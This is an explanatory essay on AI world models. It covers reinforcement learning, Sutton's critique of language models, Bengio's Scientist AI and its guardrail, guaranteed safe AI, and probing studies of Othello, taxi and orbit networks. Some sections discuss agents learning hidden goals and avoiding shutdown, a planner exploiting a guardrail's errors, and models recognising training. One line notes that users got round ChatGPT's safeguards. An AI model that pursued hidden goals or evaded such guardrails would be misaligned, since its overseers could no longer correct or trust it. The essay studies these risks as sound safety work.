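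Reinforcement learning substantially changes the objective, from predicting the token that somebody wrote, as in pre-training, to producing any sequence of tokens that achieves the outcome, including one that nobody has ever written. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a program that checks proofs. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

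### Reasoning before answering

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, but it can write down intermediate results and use them as input for the next step. Sutskever told Patel that models were bad at reasoning in several steps without writing them down, but quite good at it when allowed to "think out loud". OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in 2024, to do this at length. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 learned to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the first wasn't working.

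These habits are a form of planning in text. A model asked to schedule a product launch can write out a plan, detect that the packaging would arrive after the shipping date, and start again with a different supplier. Developers don't have to write a search procedure, because attempts that include such checks tend to score better, so training makes the checks more common.

Self-correction also partly answers the argument that errors build up. In the earlier example, the model has a 1% chance of error at each step. If it catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors, its chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%, and its chance of getting through 500 steps rises from less than 1% to about 61%. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes strong gains from giving o1 more computation while it works on an answer.

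A model that checks a plan only by reasoning about it can't find mistakes in its own assumptions. If it wrongly assumes that a supplier delivers on Sundays, more reasoning may only make it more confident. Tools help because they return information the model didn't generate. A coding agent can change a program, run the tests, read the error message and revise the change. Silver and Sutton note that developers have increasingly relied on this kind of feedback to improve coding and tool use.

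Trial and error works well when mistakes do little harm, as when changes are tested on a copy of a program. But a company can't test a price rise on all its customers and then fully undo its effects. In such cases the model has to predict the result before it acts, so LeCun's argument for foresight applies.

### The era of experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton expect most future progress to come from what agents learn by acting. Silver led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton is a founder of modern reinforcement learning and a winner of the 2024 Turing Award. In their view, the supply of human data that can still improve a strong model is running out, and that data can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet.

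The agents Silver and Sutton propose would differ from today's chatbots in how long they learn and what they learn from. A chatbot usually carries little or nothing from one conversation to the next. In their example, a health assistant would follow a person's sleep, activity and diet for months and adjust its advice to the results. Some of its steps might bring no benefit at first, or even a small loss, if they helped reach a later goal.

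Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from consequences. At present a human expert often judges an answer before anyone has acted on it, so a model can't learn a better strategy than the expert can recognise. In their example, an expert who reads a cake recipe can guess whether the cake will be good. Someone who has eaten the cake can report how it tasted, which is still a human judgement but measures a result.

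A single measure such as profit or heart rate would be a poor guide to what a user wants. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a second network that turns a request such as "improve my fitness" into a combination of signals, such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. The network would adjust that combination over time based on the user's satisfaction. They present this as one possible design and report no experiment with it.

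They also suggest that the agent learn a world model that predicts the effects of its actions, including the reward. The health assistant could then estimate how recommending a gym would affect a user's sleep before doing so. This position is close to LeCun's, but they believe that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to start the company Ineffable Intelligence (Fortune, 2026).

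### Sutton's objection to language models

Sutton is much more critical of language models when he speaks for himself. In an interview that Patel published as *Richard Sutton* in 2025, he said that language models have no model of the world themselves but imitate people who do. He argued that they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

He also denied that next-token prediction is a goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right thing to say, and so no way to test whether what the model has learned is true. An agent that predicts the result of its own action can compare the prediction with what happens and learn from the difference. Patel pointed out that a language model will predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton answered that the model won't change if the user's reply differs from the prediction.

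Most of this is right as a description of pre-training. It is less convincing for a model trained by reinforcement to make software pass its tests, since the tests provide a goal and a way to check whether the attempt succeeded. Sutton agreed that systems doing mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considers the physical and social world different because its rules have to be learned from experience.

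Sutton went further in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), recorded after he and Javed, his former student, founded the company Oak Lab. He estimated that fluent language is about a quarter of intelligence and said that no system in the field both learns a model and plans with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions, which he contrasted with models that predict only the next second or less. V-JEPA 2 seems to be a counterexample to Sutton's claim but not to Javed's narrower one, because it predicts only a quarter of a second ahead.

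### The laboratories' reply

Patel replied to Sutton that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point from which it can learn by experience. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he called imitation learning a form of reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The comparison is not quite exact, because in pre-training the model's guess doesn't affect which token comes next. But his practical point holds, because reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from, and pre-training enables the model to produce them.

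Sutton doesn't deny that starting from human knowledge could work in principle. He objects that researchers who did so in the past became attached to it, and that methods which learned from experience and computation eventually overtook theirs. His argument rests on the history of the field and allows for language models to make a lot of progress before that happens. Patel expects them to reach general intelligence and then build successors that work more as Sutton proposes.

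Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defended the laboratories' approach in *Dario Amodei*, an interview Patel published in 2026. He said performance on a wide variety of tasks improves steadily with more reinforcement learning, as it did with more pre-training. Patel noted that no one has published a general scaling law for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't fully check Amodei's claim.

Patel raised a version of Sutton's objection that concerned efficiency, asking Amodei why companies would need to build special training environments for using a spreadsheet or a web browser if these models could learn as people do. Amodei answered that the aim is for models to generalise from broad training, rather than to learn every skill separately. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, was trained on a narrow range of text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 generalised better after training on a broad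 sample of the internet. He expects generalisation to improve similarly as reinforcement learning expands from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

He conceded that models need far more data than people do, and suggested that training partly serves the same purpose for them as evolution did for the human brain. He was also less sure about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or making a fundamental scientific discovery. He said that skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over to other tasks, but might not carry over completely. Reinforcement learning compares many scored attempts at a task, which isn't possible for a Mars mission.

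The clearest evidence from 2026 for the laboratories' view comes from tasks whose answers can be checked. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also claims leading results in software engineering and computer use. These are harder to fit into Sutton's exception for mathematics, because the model has to respond to what a computer does. The announcement doesn't separate the contributions of pre-training and reinforcement learning.

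Sutton's complaint that models stop learning once they are in use is harder to answer. Amodei says models learn well from their context, the text they can process at once, which can run to a million tokens. A model that reads a company's files can use them throughout a task. Javed agrees that context changes a model's behaviour, but he says the parameters must also be able to change. Sutton points out that language models formed their concepts through such changes during training, and he wants this to continue while they are in use. But updating a network after each new example tends to damage what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

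Some products already learn from use. Javed mentions the software company Cursor, which updates its code-completion model with data from many users at once. That method wouldn't let one company teach its own copy about its own customers. Sutton believes that better algorithms can cure catastrophic forgetting, partly by letting some parameters change much more slowly than others. Javed thinks that developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use those algorithms. Fortune reports that Jerry Tworek, a senior researcher at OpenAI who helped build the present systems, left to start a company that will look for new ways to make AI learn continuously.

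## The view that AI should understand the world without pursuing goals

LeCun and the leading laboratories disagree about how to build AI that acts well, whereas Yoshua Bengio, a neural network pioneer and Turing Award winner, argues that developers should build AI that understands cause and effect but has no goals of its own. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it. TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports his view that AI can speed up science without becoming an agent. A related approach, guaranteed safe AI, lets AI systems act, but only after a separate program has proved that serious harm is unlikely. Both proposals use causal knowledge mainly to check actions rather than to choose them.

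### The case against goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that the danger comes from combining great ability with agency. Nobody knows how to specify a goal without loopholes, and a system trained on the right goal may learn a different one that produces the same behaviour in tests. Whatever its goal, an agent can usually pursue it better if nobody switches it off.

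They trace the problem to both stages of today's training. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate people, including people who deceive, and reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching an outcome. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would learn to explain what people do instead of imitating them. A model can predict an agent's behaviour without pursuing goals itself, just as a fraud detector can predict a thief's next move without trying to steal.

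### How a Scientist AI would answer a question

The 2025 design has two parts. The first, which Bengio and colleagues call the world model, proposes theories that could explain the data. This world model is broader than a single transition function because the system keeps several rival theories of how the world works. The second part, the inference machine, uses these theories to give probabilistic answers to questions.

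The two-column discount records show how this would help. One theory is that discounts put customers off and cut renewals from 80% to 59%. Another is that risk of leaving is a confounder, and that discounts actually raise renewals from 65% to 72.5%. Both theories fit the records perfectly, so the records can't favour either. If the system starts by giving the first theory a probability of 30% and the second 70%, it will end with the same probabilities. Its answers average over the two:

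P(renew | do(discount)) = 0.3 × 59% + 0.7 × 72.5% = 68.45%

P(renew | do(no discount)) = 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 65% = 69.5%

The near tie comes from not knowing which theory is right, since each theory on its own predicts a clear effect. The next step is therefore to run the experiment for which they predict different results. Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilities like these can guide the design of experiments without a reinforcement-learning agent. But the answers depend on the initial 30% and 70%, and on the system having generated the second theory at all.

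Most of the data a system could learn from is text, which contains errors, lies and opinions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting the training data to separate facts from claims. If a brochure says that discounts build loyalty, the rewritten data would record as fact only that the brochure said so. Whether discounts build loyalty would be an unknown with its own probability. A network called the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true among the explanations for why someone made it, and a second network, the Predictor, estimates how likely each explanation is. A user can then ask whether discounts build loyalty, rather than what a brochure would say about them.

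The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement y in context x after taking all the data D into account:

P(y | x, D)

This target depends only on the data and on the prior, the probabilities the system starts with. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually explain text better than opinions alone, because one fact can account for what many unrelated people write. A popular myth would be a harder case, since people might agree on it because they copied one another. Bengio and colleagues treat the assumption as something to test in a working system.

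### Keeping goals out of training

A forecasting model can acquire a goal if developers select it for the effects of its forecasts. Suppose a company tries several models that predict which customers will leave, and keeps the one whose use leads to the most renewals. The company may unintentionally choose a model that exaggerates the risk, because alarming forecasts make account managers work harder.

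Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to be "consequence-invariant". Training may reward a Predictor for matching the posterior, including on questions about the future, but never for what happens after someone uses its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes. It also rules out choosing between versions of the Predictor by their accuracy in use, which is a normal thing for a company to do.

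Their formal definition uses symmetry. If two futures are equally likely under the prior, swapping them should not change the training. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down at random and each published forecast shifts the odds. A Predictor with this symmetry can't steer the number towards 5 from every starting point, because it would have to steer equally hard towards −5 from the mirror-image positions. It could still steer towards zero, which is its own mirror image. They prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry, but a partly trained Predictor may not.

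The Predictor would also serve as a guardrail on its own answers or on another agent's actions. For a specified harm H with probability p, the guardrail compares the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), with and without the action, and blocks the action if the increase reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would block an action that raised the risk from 0.1% to 0.3%, an increase of 1.10 in the log-odds. It would allow one that raised the risk from 40% to 60%, an increase of 0.81, so a company might also want an absolute limit on risk. If ten permitted actions each raised the log-odds by 0.9 and the effects accumulated, the odds of harm would rise about 8,000-fold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers must check the whole series of actions separately.

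Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would add more than a set amount of risk even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised networks are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply the share in any group. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous network after training would be at most one in 1,000. The proof is short. In every group, the share of dangerous networks after training is at most C × R, so the overall share can't be higher.

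It is hard to show that R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together. If a plan needed 20 of them, each with an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10⁴⁰. But errors in a neural network are often related, and a single error about a chemical could produce all 20. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in training favours dangerous networks, though they accept that accidental correlations could. Neither number can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find them wouldn't prove it.

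The theorem also measures danger by the posterior rather than by what would actually happen. The 2025 paper said that a Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, because training has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. But more computation can't reveal a hazard if the data contain too little information about it.

### What LawZero has published

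LawZero's research page lists the 2025 paper along with a non-technical overview of the design and an experiment on existing language models. In the experiment, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families often answered perfectly. The researchers discuss whether a similar ability could let a model recognise that it is being trained.

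The safety case followed in July 2026. According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), it covers the danger that the Predictor develops hidden goals. It does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on the Predictor. It sets requirements for rewriting the training data but gives no finished algorithm. None of these papers reports a working Scientist AI. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate core components.

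### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that a test can reveal a failure, but passing it doesn't rule out other failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of release. The paper calls for developers of high-risk AI to provide numerical guarantees, as engineers do for aircraft and nuclear plants. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

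Their scheme has a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. The verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Bengio is a co-author. A Scientist AI could in principle supply the probabilities.

Suppose a delivery robot has a camera and a laser scanner, each of which misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters. The specification allows both to miss the same pedestrian at most once in 100,000 encounters. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard engineering rule that two independent parts, each with a failure rate of at most 1/n, fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Using this rule, the verifier calculates one double miss in a million encounters and approves the robot.

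But suppose 1% of encounters take place in fog, where each sensor misses 9% of pedestrians. Each sensor can still average one miss per 1,000 encounters, since fog accounts for only 0.9 of those misses. Even if the sensors fail independently in fog, both will miss 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.81%, of the pedestrians there. That makes 81 double misses per million encounters, about eight times the permitted rate. The verifier's arithmetic is correct, but the world model omits the weather, which can cause both sensors to fail. The discount records were misleading for a similar reason, because they omitted customers' risk of leaving.

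A more cautious world model would not assume that the sensors fail independently. The verifier could then prove only that double misses are no more common than single ones, giving a limit of one in 1,000. That limit holds in the fog but is far too high to meet the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that world models overestimate possible effects where feasible. Doing so here would keep the robot off the road until its developers had modelled the fog or restricted the robot to clear weather.

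### ARIA changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began funding work on this idea in 2024 through a programme called Safeguarded AI, whose first director was David Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and mathematical proofs to control the risks of other AI agents.

In November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI for this work. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, now directs the programme. In its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she says that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the cancelled part to tools for mathematical modelling and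 proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. An earlier American military research project showed that software with mathematical proofs of correctness could withstand sustained attacks, even on a manned helicopter. Writing such proofs for large systems used to take too much human work, but AI may greatly reduce that work. Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. By May 2026, ARIA had committed all its money for tools but still had some for applications. The programme ends in late 2027.

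### When a question-answerer becomes a planner

A user who wants more renewals could ask a Scientist AI for the probability of success for each possible action, then carry out the action with the highest one:

best action = the a with the highest P(goal | do(a))

A short program can repeat this after every result. This is planning, even though the Predictor itself has no goal.

Bengio accepts this objection. He told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in April 2026 that the same questions can turn an honest predictor into an agent, and that he is designing such an agent. Its program would ask the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He replies that people can then see where the goals are. In the 2026 design, the goals are in ordinary code that people can audit, and the guardrail can block any action.

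Visible goals would be an improvement over goals hidden in a network, but people can still write them badly. Searching for the best action can also exploit the guardrail's errors. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, a planner that considers 10,000 harmful plans will find about ten that pass. The search may prefer those ten because they score well on the user's goal. The argument that danger requires many coordinated mistakes by the Predictor doesn't help here, because the planner only has to find isolated ones. Bengio told Wiblin that similar mathematics can provide guarantees for the agent, but the published theorem doesn't cover this case.

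### Forecasts that change events

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) discusses performative prediction, in which a forecast affects the outcome it predicts. This problem affects even a system that only makes forecasts. For example, a forecast of inflation can change how people spend, and so change inflation.

A bank run is an extreme example. Suppose depositors trust a system that forecasts runs. If it puts the chance of a run at 5%, they stay calm and the chance really is 5%. If it says 99%, they rush to withdraw and the chance becomes 99%. Both forecasts are accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a run and 0 otherwise. For an accurate forecast p, this error averages p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for the 5% forecast and 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. A system rewarded for accuracy after publication would therefore learn to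 cause the run.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues' first answer was to ask what would happen in a world where the system didn't exist or had no influence. This removes the system's reward for causing a run. But a central bank that plans to publish the forecast also needs to know what will happen once people read it.

The 2026 design treats publication as an intervention. The surrounding program looks for a forecast q that would remain correct after publication:

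q = P(run | do(publish q))

Here both 5% and 99% qualify, and the program chooses between them using a rule that people have written and audited, such as preferring the less harmful outcome. If no forecast qualifies, the program can choose the one that comes closest or publish nothing. Because the Predictor trains on fixed data, it gets no reward for making its own forecasts come true. The choice of q still influences what depositors do, so whoever writes the rule has some power over them.

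### Competition from agents

In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete tools in the market. A tool that waits for a person to approve every step is slower than an agent that acts immediately. He also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

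Bengio replied in part that a guardrail can work with agents other companies build. He also said that his method can reuse most of the data and techniques behind today's models, needn't cost more and might produce more capable systems. Wiblin doubted the last point, since companies would presumably invest in a method that gave them better models. Bengio answered that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition kept companies focused on small improvements to what they already had.

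The scale of the work favours Gwern's side. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April 2026, but a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Bengio wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another. ARIA's experience suggests such an agreement may not come soon.

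Proof could still have commercial value where mistakes are expensive. Ammann argues that organisations miss out on useful AI because they can't trust it. She expects guarantees to make it usable in work such as balancing electricity grids and designing clinical trials. A company in one of these fields might choose a slower system with a proof over a faster one without.

### Whether a world model can be accurate enough

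The delivery robot's guarantee failed because of one missing variable, and a model of a company's customers or a national economy could be missing thousands. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest on the Effective Altruism Forum that it may be impossible to predict the actions of an AI system more intelligent than its human overseers. If they are right, a world model that includes such a system may never support a useful guarantee.

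Supporters of verification accept that models may be imperfect. Dalrymple and colleagues let a verifier use several models at once and include uncertainty that can't be expressed as a single probability. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should keep refining their models as they act, and points to research in which a learned model has a measurable error. A verifier can add that error to its estimate of the risk, though the error may be larger in unfamiliar conditions.

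Ammann's plan also includes monitors that compare new observations with the world model. This could work well for the delivery robot. The model predicts that only one of the robot's two sensors will detect the pedestrian in about 0.2% of encounters. In fog the figure would be about 16%, so a monitor could detect the mismatch after a few encounters and stop the robot. A monitor is less useful when the first warning comes after irreversible damage, as it might when a price rise drives customers away.

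ARIA's choice of cybersecurity avoids some of this difficulty, because engineers wrote the rules that software follows and can describe them precisely. For scientific models of epidemics or the economy, Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check for consistency instead of correctness, though a consistent model can still be wrong about what an action will do.

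## Do systems trained to predict hold usable world models?

Sutskever's compression argument implies that a network that predicts its data well enough will model whatever produced the data. LeCun and Sutton doubt this. Researchers have tested the idea mostly on small networks in domains with known rules, such as board games, city streets and planetary orbits, where they can compare what a network has learned with the truth.

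*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review for economists, finds no accepted standard for testing whether a network holds a world model and warns that different tests can lead to different conclusions. Three tests are common, and a network may pass one and fail another.

The reading test checks whether the network's internal activity encodes the state of the world. Researchers train a small separate program, called a probe, to predict the state from that activity. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. Suppose a network forecasts which customers will renew. A probe might recover each customer's number of complaints from the network's activity even if the forecast depends only on the length of the contract.

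Researchers can detect this with the editing test. They alter the activity so that the probe reads a different number of complaints, then check whether the forecast changes to match.

The transfer test gives the network a few examples of a new task that depends on the same state. A network that organises its data by that state should learn the task quickly and perform it correctly on new cases.

Many of these studies use "world model" to mean only a representation of the present state, which is just part of what a planner needs.

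### Othello-GPT

In the game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs flips them. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a network, now known as Othello-GPT, that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without being given the rules or a description of the board. The game allows far too many move sequences for a network to memorise.

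Probes could nevertheless recover the board from the network's activity. When researchers edited that activity to change a disc, the network mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that even a linear probe, which only adds up weighted numbers, could recover the board. The probe worked well when it labelled discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, and less well when it labelled them as black or white. Researchers can therefore miss a representation by looking for it in the wrong form.

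Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later repeated the reading test on larger models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Othello and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

But being able to read the board from the network doesn't tell us how the network computes it. Researchers who analysed Othello-GPT in 2024 found many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule might flip a particular disc if the last move was on a certain square and the squares beyond hold certain colours. Their best guess was that the network had learned a "bag of heuristics", although they couldn't rule out that it also contained a single compact procedure.

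A large enough collection of such rules can work as well as a general procedure in familiar positions, so the difference should appear in unfamiliar ones. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, compared two versions of Othello-GPT, one trained on random legal moves and the other on championship games. When the researchers replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones, the network trained on random moves still played near-perfect games, but the other failed immediately. Championship players avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones, so their games give a network little evidence of whether an unplayed move is illegal or just bad.

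### Taxi routes with forced detours

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on taxi rides in New York. The networks could produce valid routes between places they hadn't seen paired in training. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by those routes, it barely resembled the city and included streets with impossible orientations. The networks also had trouble when the researchers forced detours, whereas a network with a correct map could have found another route from wherever it ended up.

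The researchers also compared different routes to the same intersection. If a network tracks its location, it should accept the same onward journeys after either route. One network passed this test every time when they checked only the next turn, but its score fell to 50% when they checked longer journeys. The next-turn test missed this weakness because many intersections allow the same next turn but lead to different places.

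In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the Manhattan data with a different method. They trained it to predict eight tokens ahead and to bring its internal predictions closer to the activity it would have after seeing the true tokens. This resembles a JEPA, which also learns to predict encodings.

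| Measure | Next-token training | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Valid routes, no detours | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Probe reads the current intersection | 92.6% | 96.7% |
| Onward journeys accepted after both of two routes to the same place | 10.8% | 14.3% |
| Valid routes, with random detours | 69.2% | 73.3% |

A network with a correct map would score 100% on every row. The network trained on next tokens did well on the reading test, yet it treated most onward journeys differently depending on how it had reached the intersection. Detours were rare, with a 1% chance at each step, so some routes would have had none. The failure rate on routes with a detour must therefore have been higher than the table shows. The new method narrowed the gap, but most of it remained.

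### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also gives information that the ellipses alone do not, such as how strongly the sun pulls on a planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

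The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded each system as a sequence of positions. They turned the positions into tokens by dividing each axis into 7,000 intervals. The data came to 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next token. It had 109 million parameters, about as many as an early language model.

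The network predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Even for predictions 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets didn't move.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict forces. They began with our solar system and supplied the true force for 1% of the observations. Positions and masses determine the force, so a network that already represented them should have needed few examples. But the network predicted the forces poorly.

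In a larger test, the network trained on forces from 9,000 simulated systems and predicted the forces in another 1,000. The researchers applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to five samples of these predictions and got a different formula each time. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), where ∝ means "is proportional to". Three of the five formulas left out distance.

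As a check, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a basic method that estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the method's predictions in all five samples, so the examples and the search were good enough to find the law.

This suggests that the network had not organised what it learned around the quantities that determine force. It doesn't show that the network contained five laws of gravity, because when predictions are poor, symbolic regression partly fits their errors, which vary from sample to sample. A simpler data set, with only two bodies of similar mass in each system, didn't help. The resulting formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, in which force does fall with distance, but far too quickly at long range.

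### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues also developed a more general transfer test. Many rules can fit the same examples, and a learner's inductive bias is its preference for some of those rules over others when it meets a new case. If a network organises Othello games by the state of the board, it should also apply new rules based on that state.

To test this, the researchers tossed a coin to label each board 0 or 1. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and such sequences got the same label. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled sequences, recorded the labels it gave to others, and repeated the process with 100 sets of coin tosses. A board that wasn't among the examples has no correct label, so they measured consistency with two scores:

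- R-IB, for respecting state, is higher when two sequences that lead to the same board get the same label.
- D-IB, for distinguishing state, is higher when two sequences that lead to different boards get different labels.

Both scores are averages over the sets of coin tosses, adjusted so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The test needs both because a network that labelled everything 1 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0.

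The table shows results for three types of network on Othello. The untrained versions learned from the 100 labelled sequences without having seen any games first.

| Network | R-IB untrained | R-IB trained | D-IB untrained | D-IB trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |

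After training on 20 million games, the transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time. Yet that training didn't raise its R-IB (how well it recognises the same board), and it lowered its D-IB (how well it tells different boards apart). In the other networks, R-IB rose and D-IB fell.

The networks did better on more ordinary tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer to identify which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one. It had clearly learned something useful about the board from the games. The coin-toss test is harder because the labels depend on the exact position of every disc, whereas a rough count is often enough to tell who is ahead.

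Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. The trained transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for those with different legal moves. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the whole board often put discs in the wrong places but still got the legal moves right.

Next-token training encourages a model to treat two boards with the same legal moves alike, since they call for the same prediction. Similarly, two customers might each have a 50% chance of renewing, one because the price is too high and the other because the product keeps failing. A forecaster could treat them alike, but a planner has to distinguish them because a discount would help only the first.

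### How a transformer came to represent force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues set up the orbit experiment. The 7,000 intervals on each axis began as unrelated tokens, so the network had to learn from data that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501. It only partly succeeded. When Liu and colleagues tried to read coordinates from the codes it had learned for the tokens, they got an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud in those codes. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

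They measured the effect in a simpler experiment with waves:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

V is the number of different tokens, and D is the amount of training data in tokens. Doubling the number of intervals multiplies the error by about 2.5, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. The data must therefore grow faster than the number of intervals to keep the error from rising, and in larger experiments extra data helped less.

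Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to continue from imperfect inputs. With both changes, it predicted orbits more accurately than networks that used tokens.

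It still predicted them in Kepler's way. When the network could see the last 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues limited it to the last two positions, the R² for force rose to about 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

The equation of motion explains why. Over a short time step Δt,

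next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Two positions provide everything on the right side of the equation except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only those two positions has to work out the acceleration to predict the next one, but a network that sees 100 can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

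The experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can represent force without built-in physics, and that design choices can decide which of two good descriptions it learns. It gives less support to Sutskever's argument, because the network with the longer memory predicted orbits more accurately, so selecting for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler's description. Liu and colleagues chose a memory of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. A company modelling its customers doesn't know in advance how much of their history matters.

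Their task was also easier than the original because the central star had the same mass in every simulation, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the star's mass varied. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how hard the star is pulling on it, so a network with such a short memory couldn't reliably distinguish a heavy star from a light one.

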